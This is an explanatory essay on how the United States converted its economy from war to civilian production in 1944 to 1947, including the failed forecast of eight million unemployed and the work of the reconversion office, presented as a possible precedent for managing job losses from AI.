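# Economic reconversion after the Second World War as a precedent for managing sudden job loss from AI

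## The task facing the United States in 1945 and why it is compared with AI

Economic reconversion was the return of American factories, workers and government controls from war production to civilian production after the Second World War, mainly between 1944 and 1947. It ran alongside demobilization, the discharge of service members into civilian life. Together they ended the wartime work of at least 15 million people. Many economists and officials expected mass unemployment, but the unemployment rate rose from 1 percent in the first half of 1945 to a peak of only 4.2 percent in the spring of 1946, according to *Why Didn't the U.S. Unemployment Rate Rise at the End of WWII?* (Fujita, Ramey and Roded, 2024).

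That outcome has attracted new interest because of artificial intelligence. AI displacement means job loss or reduced hiring caused by AI doing work people were paid to do. If it came quickly and on a large scale, the government would have to help millions of people find other work or another income at short notice. 1945 is one of the few times the United States has faced a task of that size and come through with low unemployment.

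### Some economic terms

Gross national product (GNP) is the market value of everything a country's residents produce in a year. Economists now more often use gross domestic product (GDP), which covers production inside the country's borders. The two were nearly equal for the United States in the 1940s. Real GNP and real GDP are adjusted for changes in prices.

The labor force consists of everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Wartime counts usually included the armed forces. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job, and today it is normally calculated for the civilian labor force only. People who stop looking for work in order to study, keep house or rest after military service leave the labor force, so they no longer count as unemployed. The rate can therefore stay low while many people stop working, and Fujita and coauthors find that this explains an important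 part of what happened after the war.

### The war economy at its peak

The armed forces had 12.3 million members at their largest, according to *Postlude to War*, the closing part of the federal government's official history of its war administration. More than 15 million people served at some point between the start of the draft and victory over Japan. At the peak of the war effort, the armed forces and war production workers together made up about 45 percent of the labor force. Of the 1945 labor force of 64.6 million, that is roughly 29 million people, perhaps 17 million of them civilians.

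Not all of them had given up another job to do it. The labor force grew by about 10 million between 1940 and 1945, as women left their homes and young people left school to work in industry. Some of these newcomers could go back to their households or to school when the war ended. This was unusual, and it affects how far the episode can serve as a precedent.

War work was also concentrated. Aircraft, shipbuilding and ammunition plants employed 0.7 million people in 1939 and 5.6 million at their peak. The government built $16 billion worth of new production facilities and signed more than 350,000 contracts with about 40,000 firms, which in turn bought from many more. Annual national output, not adjusted for inflation, rose from $96 billion in 1939 to more than $197 billion in 1944. About 40 percent of output over the whole war period went to war purposes, and at the peak the government was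 buying almost half of industry's output.

To direct all this, federal agencies took over decisions that firms and households normally make for themselves. The War Production Board decided who could use scarce materials and for what. The Office of Price Administration set price ceilings and rationed consumer goods. The War Manpower Commission and the draft authorities limited people's freedom to choose or change jobs, and the National War Labor Board intervened in pay disputes. To end the war economy, officials therefore had to do more than find jobs for soldiers. They also had to decide when to lift each of these limits (known as decontrol), how to pay firms for work they had begun and would never finish, and what to do with the government's factories and stockpiles.

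### The shock of 1945 and 1946

Japan's surrender in August 1945 led war industries to release more than 2.5 million workers in the following month, about 4 percent of the labor force. The same share of today's labor force of roughly 170 million would be more than six million people.

Job losses varied widely between industries. By August 1945 employment in aircraft, ammunition and shipbuilding was almost 50 percent below its level in May, and 1.2 million people had lost their jobs in those three industries. Industries that could switch quickly to civilian goods lost few workers. Car makers that had been building tanks could go back to making cars, but most ammunition plants had no civilian product to switch to.

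Soldiers came home faster than the military had planned. The services had announced a points system that used length and type of service to decide who left first, and they had hoped to keep a substantial trained force. Public pressure overwhelmed that plan, and only the supply of transport limited the pace. Fujita and colleagues report that about 13 million people returned to civilian life. That is more than the wartime peak in the size of the forces, presumably because the services kept taking in recruits while they sent veterans home.

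Government purchases meanwhile fell by 70 percent within a year. Those purchases had been almost half of GDP, so the drop removed demand equal to about a third of it. Real GDP fell by 24 percent. Under Okun's law, the usual statistical link between a fall in output and a rise in unemployment, this should have raised the unemployment rate by about 12 percentage points, but the rate rose by about three. It then stayed just below 4 percent for several years, until the recession of 1949 pushed it to almost 8 percent.

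### Preparation before the surrender

The planners of 1944 had a poor precedent in the demobilization of 1918, which the United States had carried out almost without preparation. According to *Will There Be Work for All?*, a pamphlet the American Historical Association (1944) produced for soldiers' discussion groups, the country had then lacked reliable statistics on jobs and workers, a national system of employment offices, and unemployment insurance. A short boom followed the First World War, then a sharp bout of unemployment in 1921.

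By the Second World War all of these tools existed in some form, but planning for peace still met resistance. Some senior officials, particularly in the military, thought it distracted the country from winning the war. In August 1943 Congress closed the National Resources Planning Board, one of the agencies most active in postwar planning. Attitudes changed within months, as the Allies invaded Italy and the first small cutbacks in war production began. In November 1943 the Senate set up a special committee on postwar economic policy. The White House Office of War Mobilization, under James Byrnes, asked the financier Bernard Baruch to study reconversion.

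By then public opinion had settled on one point, *Postlude to War* suggests: peace could not mean going back to the economy of the late 1930s. People put the goal in various ways, such as full employment or "close to 60 million jobs", and few could say precisely how to reach it. The main steps came in this order:

| Date | Event | Role in reconversion |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1944 | Baruch-Hancock report, by Baruch and the banker John Hancock | Proposed how to settle cancelled contracts and sell surplus property |
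| June 1944 | GI Bill | Gave veterans education, unemployment pay and other help |
| July 1944 | Contract Settlement Act | Set rules for paying firms whose war contracts the government cancelled |
| October 1944 | War Mobilization and Reconversion Act | Created the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion (OWMR) to set policy and settle disputes among agencies |
| October 1944 | Surplus Property Act | Set rules for selling the government's surplus goods, land and plants |
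| August 1945 | Victory over Japan | Triggered mass contract cancellations and discharges |
| February 1946 | Employment Act | Made high employment a federal responsibility |
| 1949 | Recession | Raised unemployment to almost 8 percent |

*Postlude to War* dates the Surplus Property Act to November, but President Roosevelt signed both acts on October 3. Most of the legislation was therefore enacted at least ten months before the country needed it. Only the Employment Act came after the surrender.

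### Who has compared AI with this period

The best-known comparison comes from Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. At a forum in Seattle in August 2023, she recalled that people had wondered what the economy of the future would be when the soldiers came home. "And we gave them the GI Bill, and they created it," she said, according to the committee's *Cantwell Calls for AI Bill to Prepare Workers for Jobs of the Future*. She wanted an equivalent for AI that would retrain at least one million people, mainly through paid apprenticeships. TechTarget's *Senator seeks tech GI Bill as AI replaces jobs* described it as training for people whose jobs AI replaces, and noted that the plan had no written text or cost estimate.

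In September 2023 Axios reported that Cantwell was preparing a bill modeled on the GI Bill and comparing AI's likely effect on workers with the postwar years, when policymakers feared a depression. GeekWire's *Sen. Maria Cantwell says U.S. needs an AI Bill for education* (2024) reports that she made the case again in Seattle in May 2024, this time using prompt engineering, or wording requests to an AI system, as her example of a skill to teach.

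Cantwell took only one measure from 1945, the GI Bill, and focused mainly on its education benefit, which she credited with a great deal. It is hard to accept that new degrees kept unemployment low, because the rate peaked in the spring of 1946, when veterans who had just enrolled in college were still years from graduating. In the short run, whatever its later effect on skills and earnings, the education benefit helped by giving veterans something to do other than look for work.

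The bill that followed was narrower still. Cantwell and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, introduced the NSF AI Education Act on May 23, 2024. It would have the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds research and science education, award scholarships in AI and quantum computing and fellowships for teachers and technical workers. It would also set up AI centers at community colleges. The bill kept the goal of one million workers, but as a competition to find ways of educating that many by 2028. In July 2024 Cantwell submitted the text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, 2024). The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill itself, according to its *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Cantwell-Moran Bills to Boost AI Education*, but the bill did not become law in that Congress.

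Cantwell and Moran introduced a new version of the bill on March 2, 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Moran Introduce Bill to Boost AI Education* lists much the same contents, without the quantum scholarships. None of the listed programs pays an income to people who have lost jobs or gives them a right to training like the one every eligible veteran had. Cantwell now argued for the bill as a way to meet demand for AI expertise and out-compete China. Judging by the tracker entry in AIP's *NSF AI Education Act of 2026*, the bill had not moved in the Senate by June 2026. That month the House Science Committee approved a House version by 33 votes to 0, after voting down an amendment to allow up to eight community college centers.

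In February 2025, Rob Glew, who teaches operations management at McGill University in Montreal, responded to an estimate that AI put up to 800,000 jobs in Quebec at risk. McGill's *The economic trajectory of Post-Second World War Europe could yield lessons* (2025) quotes him comparing this with the end of arms production in Europe, which he said had occupied 40 to 50 percent of the workforce. His comparison is closer to reconversion as a whole than Cantwell's, because it covers entire industries that lost their purpose, not only returning soldiers. But the European recovery differed from the American one because much of Europe had to rebuild bombed cities and factories, while American plants were intact.

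Postwar reconversion was also cited as a precedent before the comparisons with AI, during the surge in unemployment caused by COVID-19. Marketplace's *What Postwar America Can Tell Us About Today’s Record Unemployment* quoted Gary Richardson, a former historian of the Federal Reserve System, who judged the postwar and pandemic transitions similar in magnitude. The story mentioned both the GI Bill and government-backed credit for businesses, which most of the AI comparisons do not.

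By contrast, one of the fullest recent arguments for a jobs policy on AI does not discuss 1945. In *On AI* (2026), Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues for full employment, with new jobs in fields such as care, rather than equal cash payments to everyone. His model is the New Deal of the 1930s, when the government hired the unemployed directly. Roosevelt's job programs responded to unemployment that had already reached 24.9 percent, whereas the reconversion planners were trying to prevent mass unemployment. With unemployment at 4.1 percent in November 2026, by Sperling's figure, and 70 percent of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities, the country's position is arguably closer to that of 1944 than 1933.

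Recent experience is a poor guide to rapid change in the labor market, which is another reason to look back to 1945. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) measured how much the mix of occupations in the United States changed over nearly 150 years. They found that the years from 1940 to 1970 were more disruptive than any decade of the digital era, and that those from 1990 to 2017 were the most stable on record. However, the 1940 to 1970 finding covers three decades of shifts out of farming and into factories and offices, not the eighteen months or so of reconversion, and the study predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

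Hardly anyone has compared AI with the reconversion program as a whole. People writing about AI have almost entirely ignored the settlement of cancelled contracts, the tax refunds for companies, the coordinating office and the timing of decontrol, and any link between those measures and AI displacement is mostly inference. Unemployment stayed low in 1946, but that does not prove that the reconversion laws caused it, since families with wartime savings and many postponed purchases might have kept the economy going without those laws. A government preparing for AI displacement needs to know which of the measures worked, why, and under what conditions they would work again.

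## The forecast of eight million unemployed

In the autumn of 1945 American newspapers reported that government economists expected eight million people to be out of work in 1946. The economist Lawrence Klein recalled the headlines a year later in a review of the forecasts, and John Cochrane quotes that review at length.

Most economists in Washington used the theory of John Maynard Keynes, the British economist who had argued in the 1930s that total spending determines how much firms produce and how many people they employ. War purchases had taken the United States from mass unemployment to full employment. If the government stopped buying, war workers would lose their wages and spend less, shops would order less from factories, and factories would lay off more people.

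In a 1943 essay quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Post-war “austerity”* (2012), Paul Samuelson, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, considered what would happen if the war ended suddenly and the government rushed to discharge its soldiers, drop price controls and cut its deficits. He predicted "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation" that any economy had faced. In *Unemployment Ahead*, published in The New Republic, he called wartime prosperity "artificial" because it rested on $100 billion of government spending, half of it deficit-financed. He estimated that even the car, aircraft, shipbuilding and electronics industries, which had the best postwar prospects, could not keep a third of their wartime jobs.

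### How the forecast worked

Everett Hagen headed the fiscal policy division of the OWMR, the White House agency in charge of reconversion. During 1945 he collected projections from other economists, and just after Japan surrendered he prepared a "more favorable" and a "less favorable" version whose range covered nearly all of the others. Both put unemployment at 8.1 million in the first quarter of 1946, or about 13 percent of the labor force. By the middle of 1947, unemployment fell to 5.6 million in the more favorable version and rose to 9.3 million in the less favorable one.

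*Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period* (Hagen and Kirkpatrick, 1947) sets out the method. Hagen divided all spending on goods and services into "autonomous" spending, which he could estimate without first knowing the level of output, and "induced" spending, which he had to work out from output.

For the first quarter of 1946, the more favorable version had four autonomous items, all at annual rates and in the prices of early 1945:

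- government spending of $49.0 billion, based on the official schedules for war purchases and discharges
- private capital formation (construction, equipment, additions to stocks and net exports) of $13.3 billion
- consumer spending on durable goods, such as cars and refrigerators, of $10.5 billion
- rent of $6.0 billion

Hagen treated durable goods and rent as autonomous because he expected shortages, rather than incomes, to limit them. The estimates of business investment were the least secure. Manufacturers had told the Department of Commerce that they planned to spend $4.5 billion on plant and equipment in the year after victory in Europe. Manufacturing had made up about a quarter of such investment before the war, so Hagen multiplied by four to get $18 billion. He reduced this to $15 or $16 billion for the first year in which materials were freely available, since some of the spending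 would come later and some would go on war surplus.

The induced part covered nondurable goods, such as food and clothing, and services other than rent. Hagen calculated it in two steps. Each additional dollar of output would add about 47 cents to households' disposable income, with the rest going mainly to taxes, company profits and savings on unemployment benefits. Households would then spend about 63 cents of each additional dollar of disposable income on nondurables and services, as they had between 1929 and 1940. Multiplying the two gives about 29 cents of spending for each dollar of output. With the constant terms included, the equation for the first half of 1946 was:

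Spending on nondurables and services = 36.9 + 0.294 × GNP

Hagen adjusted this by adding $2 billion for nondurables that people had put off buying and subtracting $3.5 billion for services that were still short of staff and premises. Adding up all the constant amounts gives 114.2, so:

GNP = 114.2 + 0.294 × GNP

GNP = 114.2 ÷ (1 − 0.294) = 161.8

Dividing by 0.706 magnifies errors in the autonomous items. If one of them is $10 billion too low, forecast output is too low by 10 ÷ 0.706, or about $14 billion. The missing $10 billion would have become income for people who would have spent part of it, creating income for others.

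Hagen estimated civilian jobs by subtracting military pay and interest on the public debt from output, then dividing the result by expected output per worker. He assumed that output per hour would fall by 6 percent by the third quarter of 1946, partly because munitions plants had produced more value per hour than the rest of the economy. He also assumed that the working week outside farming would shrink from 44.6 hours to 40. This gave 46.5 million civilian jobs. He estimated the labor force at 62.8 million, including 8.2 million in the armed forces, which left 8.1 million unemployed.

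Hagen did not regard this as a strict forecast. He had left out emergency public works because the exercise was partly to find out whether the country would need them, and he meant the unemployment figure to measure slack in the economy rather than to predict the official count. According to Michael Sapir, who had worked on a similar set of projections as a government economist, the press, business and other economists took it as a prediction anyway (*Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period*, 1949).

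### Forecast and outcome

Sapir compared the more favorable version of Hagen's forecast with what happened in the first quarter of 1946. Money figures are in billions of dollars at annual rates, and numbers of people are in millions.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Output (GNP) | 161.8 | 183.7 |
| Government spending | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Private capital formation | 13.3 | 23.1 |
| Consumer spending | 99.5 | 121.0 |
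| Labor force | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Civilian employment | 46.5 | 51.3 |
| Armed forces | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Unemployed | 8.1 | 2.7 |

Part of the gap in output comes from rising prices, because Hagen's forecast was in early 1945 prices and the outcomes are in 1946 prices. Sapir put actual output at $175.4 billion in early 1945 prices, which makes the forecast about $14 billion too low instead of $22 billion, although he warned that the price data were crude.

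The unemployment forecast was three times the actual figure, though the forecasts of the larger labor figures were proportionally much closer. Hagen put the labor force 3.6 million (6 percent) too high and civilian employment 4.8 million (9 percent) too low. He also put the armed forces 3.0 million too high, which partly offset these errors and left the unemployment forecast 5.4 million too high. Sapir's explanation was that unemployment is a small residual, calculated by subtracting employment from the labor force, so errors in the other figures carry over into it.

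W. S. Woytinsky, an economist who worked on social security for the government, thought this condemned the method. In *Comments on "Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period"* (Woytinsky, Nienstaedt and colleagues, 1947), he calculated that ordinary errors of about 3 percent in each of the main components could throw the unemployment figure off by as much as eight million. Hagen replied that every method has this problem, because unemployment is by nature "a small final residual in a chain of causation". He was right about the arithmetic, but it also means that his method was least reliable for unemployment, the figure officials most wanted.

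### Where the errors came from

Hagen's errors in autonomous spending had little effect on his forecast because they nearly cancelled out. He underestimated private capital formation by $9.8 billion, which alone would have lowered his output figure by about $14 billion, but he overestimated government spending by $9.4 billion.

Consumer spending was $21.5 billion above the forecast, almost all of the gap in output. About half of the excess came about because households had more income after tax than Hagen expected, $138.1 billion instead of $120.9 billion. Their income was higher because output was higher, Congress cut taxes more than he had assumed, and veterans received larger payments. The other half came about because people spent more out of a given income. Sapir calculated that even with the correct income figure, the forecasters' rules would have predicted consumer spending of only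 $110.8 billion, against the actual $121.0 billion.

Klein (1946), in *A Post-Mortem on Transition Predictions of National Product*, blamed the forecasting rules. Before the war, households' total spending had followed their income closely. During the war they could not buy cars or appliances, and they saved the money instead of spending more on food and clothing. Hagen and his colleagues therefore forecast each type of spending separately, which amounted to assuming that money not spent on cars would still go into savings. After the war, much of that money went on food, clothing and entertainment, partly because households had large wartime savings and most rationing had ended. The prewar rule for total spending, applied to actual income, gives $118.6 billion, which is much closer to actual spending. Sapir found this explanation persuasive but incomplete, because by late 1946 consumers were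 spending about $5 billion a year more than that rule implied.

The remaining errors concerned the labor market. Hagen admitted in February 1946 that he had not considered that many veterans might rest before looking for work. He estimated that this alone had kept between 1.5 and 2 million people out of the civilian labor force since November, though it had reduced unemployment by less than that. Other war workers had also left the labor force faster than he expected. Makers of durable goods also kept on staff while they converted their plants, partly because wartime profits taxes lowered the after-tax cost of wages. Hagen thought these retained workers had made his estimate of employment in late 1945 almost a million too low.

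His assumption about output per hour was roughly correct. All the forecasters also correctly assumed that government spending would collapse, though it fell further than they expected. They understood the shock well but misjudged how households, firms and veterans would respond to it.

### The economists who expected a boom

Not every forecaster shared Washington's view. In a 1947 article that Cafe Hayek quotes, Woytinsky counted about thirty forecasts, about half of which had predicted inflation instead of depression. He credited the correct ones to Richard Bissell, Edwin George, Sumner Slichter, Rufus Tucker, the Brookings Institution, *Fortune* magazine, the Committee for Economic Development (a business-backed research group) and himself. Among those who had been wrong he listed Hagen, the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and many others, nearly all of them followers of Keynes. Woytinsky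 was not a neutral judge, and he sorted forecasts of very different quality into two groups. But Sapir, whose own forecast had been wrong, thought he was probably right that the model builders had done worst.

Woytinsky started from earlier wars, and the first part of his *Postwar Economic Perspectives* examined the aftermath of the First World War. From such cases he argued that households save in wartime for things they mean to buy when peace comes, while firms build up reserves and postpone investment. Both would want to spend as soon as goods appeared, so manufacturers would be able to sell whatever they could make and would be short of workers rather than customers. He took 2.5 million as the normal number of people between jobs at full employment, and assumed that the postwar figure would be a little lower because employers would be competing for staff. He predicted 2.3 million unemployed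 in August 1946, and the actual figure was 2.1 million.

This success was less complete than it looks. Woytinsky made the estimates in the summer and early autumn of 1945 but published them only in March 1946. Sapir pointed out that Woytinsky's forecast of output for 1946 was $5 billion lower than Hagen's. Woytinsky could combine low output with full employment only by assuming that productivity would fall much more steeply than it did.

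Tucker, who also preferred to compare the present with the past, published his projection in January 1945, months before Hagen's. He projected consumer spending of $111.0 billion for the year from July 1945, while Hagen projected $100.0 billion. The actual figure was $112.7 billion. Tucker expected 4.15 million unemployed, about twice the number recorded, but he argued that this was nearly right if one counted veterans who were studying or drawing the readjustment allowance, the GI Bill's unemployment payment.

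Klein also reached the right answer, using a Keynesian model much more elaborate than Hagen's. *Lawrence R. Klein 1920–2013* (Bjerkholt, 2014) reports that he was then building a 16-equation model of the American economy at the Cowles Commission, a research institute in Chicago. In 1945 Albert Hart of the Committee for Economic Development asked him for a trial run. Klein expected it to confirm the coming depression, and warned that data from the 1930s would bias it that way. Instead, the results pointed to high activity and inflation. When he took them to Washington, economists there told him to wait until mid-1946, when they expected six million unemployed. He never published the run, because the model was unfinished and the data were poor. Still, it shows that a forecaster could use Keynes's theory and a system of equations without predicting a depression.

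### Forecasting a shock without precedent

Hagen based his rules for consumer spending on data from 1929 to 1940. Households in those years never had both large savings and a long list of postponed purchases, so the data could not show how people in that position would behave. Woytinsky got better results by choosing the First World War as his precedent, but nobody could test that choice beforehand. That war had led to a boom and then to the slump of 1921, and a forecaster could have stressed either. With some thirty forecasts split about evenly, several economists were bound to be right whatever happened. Sapir thought the real test would be whether the same people succeeded the next time. Forecasts of job losses from AI face a similar difficulty, since the available data come from slower changes.

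Sapir noted that a margin of error of $10 billion either way on output, which would have been a good result in 1945, meant a gap of five or six million unemployed between the two ends of the range. The government would need to restrain demand if unemployment was at the low end and create emergency jobs if it was at the high end. He suggested that forecasters give ranges instead of single figures, but admitted that the range might be too wide to guide policy.

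In his comments on Sapir's review, Klein argued that if a forecast leaves open both inflation and depression, the government should give the agencies responsible for each enough resources to deal with the worst case in the range. He added that how far to go should depend on the cost of each program and the damage from choosing wrongly. The United States was in roughly this position in August 1945. Price controls were still in force in case demand ran too high, and veterans already had a right to unemployment pay in case it ran too low.

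## The reconversion office and the sale of government war plants

Everett Hagen made his forecast at the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion (OWMR), the agency that would have had to respond if eight million people had lost their jobs. Its job was to coordinate other agencies' plans and settle their disagreements, but it ran no factories and paid no benefits itself.

### From the Baruch-Hancock report to the act of 1944

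Until late 1943 nobody in Washington was in charge of planning for peace. The War Production Board studied how factories might convert, the Army and Navy each wrote their own rules for cancelled contracts, and many other agencies had a few people working quietly on reconversion. Baruch's unit in Byrnes's Office of War Mobilization brought this work together, and he and Hancock published their report in February 1944.

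Most of the report covered how to pay contractors, how to lend to them while they waited, and how to sell what the government owned. Baruch and Hancock advised the military to cancel contracts as soon as it could spare them, and to time the cancellations to match the growth of civilian output. They wanted the War Production Board to manage the restart of civilian production because they thought the agencies that had mobilized the economy could best reverse the process. They also asked for "X-day" plans listing the orders the government would cancel and the plants it would release on the day Germany fell. They wrote much less about workers, veterans and the lifting of controls.

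President Roosevelt soon issued three executive orders that put many of these recommendations into effect. One, on February 19, created the Surplus War Property Administration under Will Clayton, who became responsible for selling the government's surplus. Another, on February 24, less than two weeks after the report appeared, created the Retraining and Reemployment Administration, whose head was responsible for finding work for veterans and war workers. Both agencies became part of Byrnes's office.

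Congress did not give these bodies a basis in law until October. The political scientist V. O. Key noted in *The Reconversion Phase of Demobilization* (1944) that some of the bills would have given the director a "Bureau of Programs" to track progress and draft plans, much as the National Resources Planning Board had done before Congress closed it. That version failed because it also contained generous unemployment insurance. The House then removed wider unemployment coverage from the Senate's later bill. The final law let the director coordinate plans, but it gave him no planning bureau and created no new benefit for civilians who lost their jobs.

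### The director's powers

The text of the War Mobilization and Reconversion Act appears in *Title 50.-War, Appendix*, part of the United States Code. The president appointed the director for two years, with the Senate's consent. The director's main powers and duties were:

- to draw up plans for the transition to peace, or have other agencies draw them up
- to issue orders to any executive agency, which had to carry them out "expeditiously" and change its own procedures where necessary
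- to settle disputes between agencies over their reconversion plans
- to require whatever reports and information he needed from agencies
- to report every quarter to the president and both houses of Congress, with proposals for new laws if he wished

Congress also put the new Office of Contract Settlement, the Surplus Property Board and the Retraining and Reemployment Administration under his general supervision. A twelve-member advisory board, including three members each with experience in business, labor and agriculture, met about twice a month. The act was due to expire on June 30, 1947.

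The director had strong powers over agencies, but he could not authorize anything that the president or the agencies lacked the power to do under other laws. He could tell the Office of Price Administration how to use its price ceilings, for example, but he could not create a benefit or spend money that Congress had not voted. The office mattered because the agencies under it controlled prices, materials and hiring. A board with the same legal powers over job losses from AI would presumably have much less to direct.

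Congress also ruled out softening the shock by spreading it over a longer period. The act barred the War and Navy Departments from keeping people in uniform to prevent unemployment. Contracting agencies had to cancel any order the war no longer required and could not continue one merely to provide jobs. The OWMR could allow work in progress to continue only if that would benefit the government or prevent serious damage to a plant. The act instead required agencies to coordinate cancellations with the restart of civilian production. When they rationed materials for civilian production, they had to reserve a share for small plants, generally those with 250 workers or fewer.

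### How the office worked

The OWMR began by asking each agency for its reconversion plans, and *Postlude to War* credits these requests with prompting agencies to prepare. A Reconversion Planning Committee, with members from 28 agencies, exchanged and coordinated the plans. A deputy director reviewed cutbacks in war orders and tried to speed up plant conversion. A construction coordinator worked with the production, price and housing agencies to restart building.

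Coordination mattered because the wartime controls depended on one another. Price ceilings stopped makers of civilian goods from outbidding munitions firms for steel. Limits on the use of materials reduced demand, which made the ceilings easier to hold. An agency that dropped its controls without warning could undermine those of another. Around the time of Germany's surrender in May 1945, the OWMR therefore asked every war agency for a program of controls suited to a war against Japan alone, and reconciled the answers with the Office of Economic Stabilization.

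In *The Road to Tokyo and Beyond* (1945), his quarterly report for July, the director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion praised the "give-and-take" among agencies and said they had reached compromises on problems that had seemed insoluble. He was judging his own office, but the report also gives evidence of practical work. In one week of June, a War Production Board committee reviewed proposed cutbacks worth $1.2 billion and shifted some of them to other plants to avoid concentrating layoffs in a few places.

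The director also estimated in the report that 6.6 million of the 51.2 million civilian jobs were in the group most exposed to cutbacks: aircraft, ships, ordnance and signal equipment, war chemicals, and the federal war agencies. The rest were in activities such as farming, shops, transport and soft goods, which did not have to convert physically. The War Manpower Commission expected only ten communities, with less than 1 percent of the industrial population, to have acute unemployment six months later. Those estimates assumed that the war with Japan would continue. The director warned that an early victory would cause greater disruption, and Japan surrendered six weeks later.

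The office settled another dispute that autumn. Julius Krug, who now led the War Production Board, wanted to abolish its controls and close it. The price controllers needed some of those controls to keep cheap clothing and other low-priced goods in production. The OWMR's director took the matter to President Truman, who agreed that most controls should go quickly but asked Krug to keep those needed to break bottlenecks in low-priced goods. The government closed the board on November 3, 1945, as Time magazine reported, and a smaller Civilian Production Administration took over about 60 of its orders.

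The director had much less success with Congress, where he could only make recommendations. The July report called better unemployment pay for civilians the "number one legislative requirement" for reconversion, but Congress defeated every proposal to broaden it. The director also wanted many more public works projects ready to start if mass unemployment appeared. The 1944 act authorized loans to states and cities for surveys and blueprints, but expressly did not commit Congress to pay for construction.

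### The dispute over early civilian production

The most bitter dispute of reconversion began before Congress passed the act. In June 1944 Donald Nelson, Krug's predecessor at the War Production Board, announced that some civilian production could restart while the war went on. Manufacturers would be able to get materials for one working model of any product they planned to sell after the war, and to buy machine tools for civilian work. He also relaxed the limits on aluminum and magnesium. His most controversial measure, the "spot authorization" plan, allowed the board's regional offices to let individual firms make civilian goods from locally available materials.

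The Army objected that new civilian jobs would draw workers away from munitions plants, and that it might need the converted factories again. It could point out that munitions output had never met its schedule. Supporters of the plan replied that the forces had never been short of supplies. They also argued that if every firm waited for victory before converting, output and jobs would fall sharply while they all retooled at once. Both risks were real, nobody knew when the war would end, and the two sides disagreed mainly about which risk was greater.

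The Army appealed to Byrnes, who postponed the plan while he reviewed it. He then approved it to start on August 15, but made each application subject to a local committee that gave heavy weight to the supply of labor. A firm needed a certificate from the War Manpower Commission that workers were available. Meanwhile, the military asked Roosevelt to remove Nelson, who agreed to go on a mission to China. Krug took over from Nelson and kept the plan.

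The first authorizations came in September. Then the German counterattack in the Ardennes pushed military orders up again, and by December the plan had practically stopped in every local labor market. Officials revived it only in April 1945. The October act had supported Nelson's position on paper by requiring agencies to allow civilian production wherever this would not interfere with the war. It also barred them from holding a firm back from civilian production just because its competitors were still doing war work. But the exception for war needs still allowed the same objections as before.

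Even without the generals, the plan would have been hard to carry out. To restart refrigerator production, officials had to release the right factories along with their suppliers of parts and materials. The procurement agencies preferred to cancel their most expensive or least satisfactory contractors first, whatever those firms could make in peacetime. *Postlude to War* maintains that in the spring of 1944, fairly small cutbacks could have freed every consumer durable goods industry from war contracts if officials had been able to place them well.

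Consumers gained few extra goods from these early programs. According to the official history, the programs still sped up conversion once the war ended, though nobody can measure the effect. Key found more progress in the hundreds of small rule changes during 1944, which let makers of baby carriages, for example, go back from wood to steel. These changes did little for total output, but they brought firms closer to normal practice.

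### Retraining and the employment offices

The Retraining and Reemployment Administration had the widest mandate for helping people but achieved the least. Its first head, General Frank Hines, who also ran the Veterans' Administration, set up a committee in each state with members from the draft system, the War Manpower Commission and the Veterans' Administration. These committees encouraged towns to open information centers where veterans could learn about their rights and where to claim them. There were 950 centers by July 1945 and eventually more than 2,700. *Postlude to War* reports that the office accomplished little else, because other agencies were better equipped for the planning it was supposed to do.

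The War Mobilization and Reconversion Act gave the Retraining and Reemployment Administration general supervision of federal work on retraining, reemployment and vocational education, but excluded the Veterans' Administration, which ran the GI Bill. Key judged that the act gave the agency somewhat less power than Roosevelt had given it by executive order. In September 1945, a month after the mass layoffs began, Truman moved it from the OWMR to the Department of Labor. Civilian war workers never had an agency with both the money and the authority to organize their retraining.

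The public employment offices had more to offer because they already existed and knew the employers. During the war the federal government ran them as a single United States Employment Service, with about 1,500 offices, and recruited more than two million people for war jobs away from their home towns. Many of these people would now need to move again. The OWMR argued that only a national service could tell workers in a town with a closed shipyard which other towns were short of labor, and tell employers in those towns where to find workers.

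The states expected to get their employment offices back. Truman asked Congress to leave the offices under federal control during reconversion, but Congress refused. He then blocked a spending bill by leaving it unsigned after Congress adjourned, which temporarily kept the offices federal. The employment service therefore did its heaviest postwar work as a national system, though its managers could not know how long federal control would last.

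### The sale of surplus property

The sale of surplus property tested the office's ability to coordinate agencies with different aims. In 1945 the OWMR estimated that the government owned about a fifth of the country's manufacturing capacity, including almost all the plants making magnesium, aircraft and synthetic rubber. Of the $16 billion the government had spent on industrial facilities, about $6 billion had gone to plants that were probably useful only for war, such as those that loaded ammunition. The other $10 billion had gone to plants that peacetime industry could use immediately or after alterations. The largest sites included the Geneva steel works in Utah, which cost $200 million, and an aircraft engine plant in Chicago, which cost $180 million. The government also had ships, trucks, clothing, land and thousands of aircraft to sell.

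Clayton's office began selling goods in 1944 through each trade's usual channels and divided the work among four agencies by type of goods. Clayton saw no need for a law until the government had more experience. Congress passed the Surplus Property Act anyway and added several conflicting purposes. Congress wanted quick sales and fair prices, but also help for favored buyers and protection against monopoly.

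Federal agencies had the first claim on surplus goods. After them came state and local governments and nonprofit institutions, and then veterans, farmers and small businesses. Surplus land had a separate order of priority that included its former owners and tenants. For industrial plants, Congress set these safeguards:

| Plant | Rule |
|---|---|
| Cost of $5 million or more | The government had to report to Congress on a planned sale |
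| Cost of $5 million or more | A lease could last no more than five years |
| Value above $10 million | The attorney general had to approve the sale |

Each rule had a sensible purpose, but together they slowed sales and could discourage buyers. A firm might have to spend heavily to convert a bomber plant, and a five-year lease gave it little time to recover the cost.

Congress also put a new three-member board in charge, a compromise between the House, which had wanted a single administrator, and the Senate, which had wanted a board of five or eight. Clayton warned that the board would not work and announced his resignation. The members' disagreements did hold up the policies that the selling agencies needed. The chairman, former Senator Guy Gillette, resigned after six months and recommended a single administrator. Truman asked Congress for that change in July 1945, and Congress agreed.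 The director of the OWMR supervised the board but could not replace it, because Congress had established it by law. In his July 1 report, he described steady progress and did not mention the deadlock.

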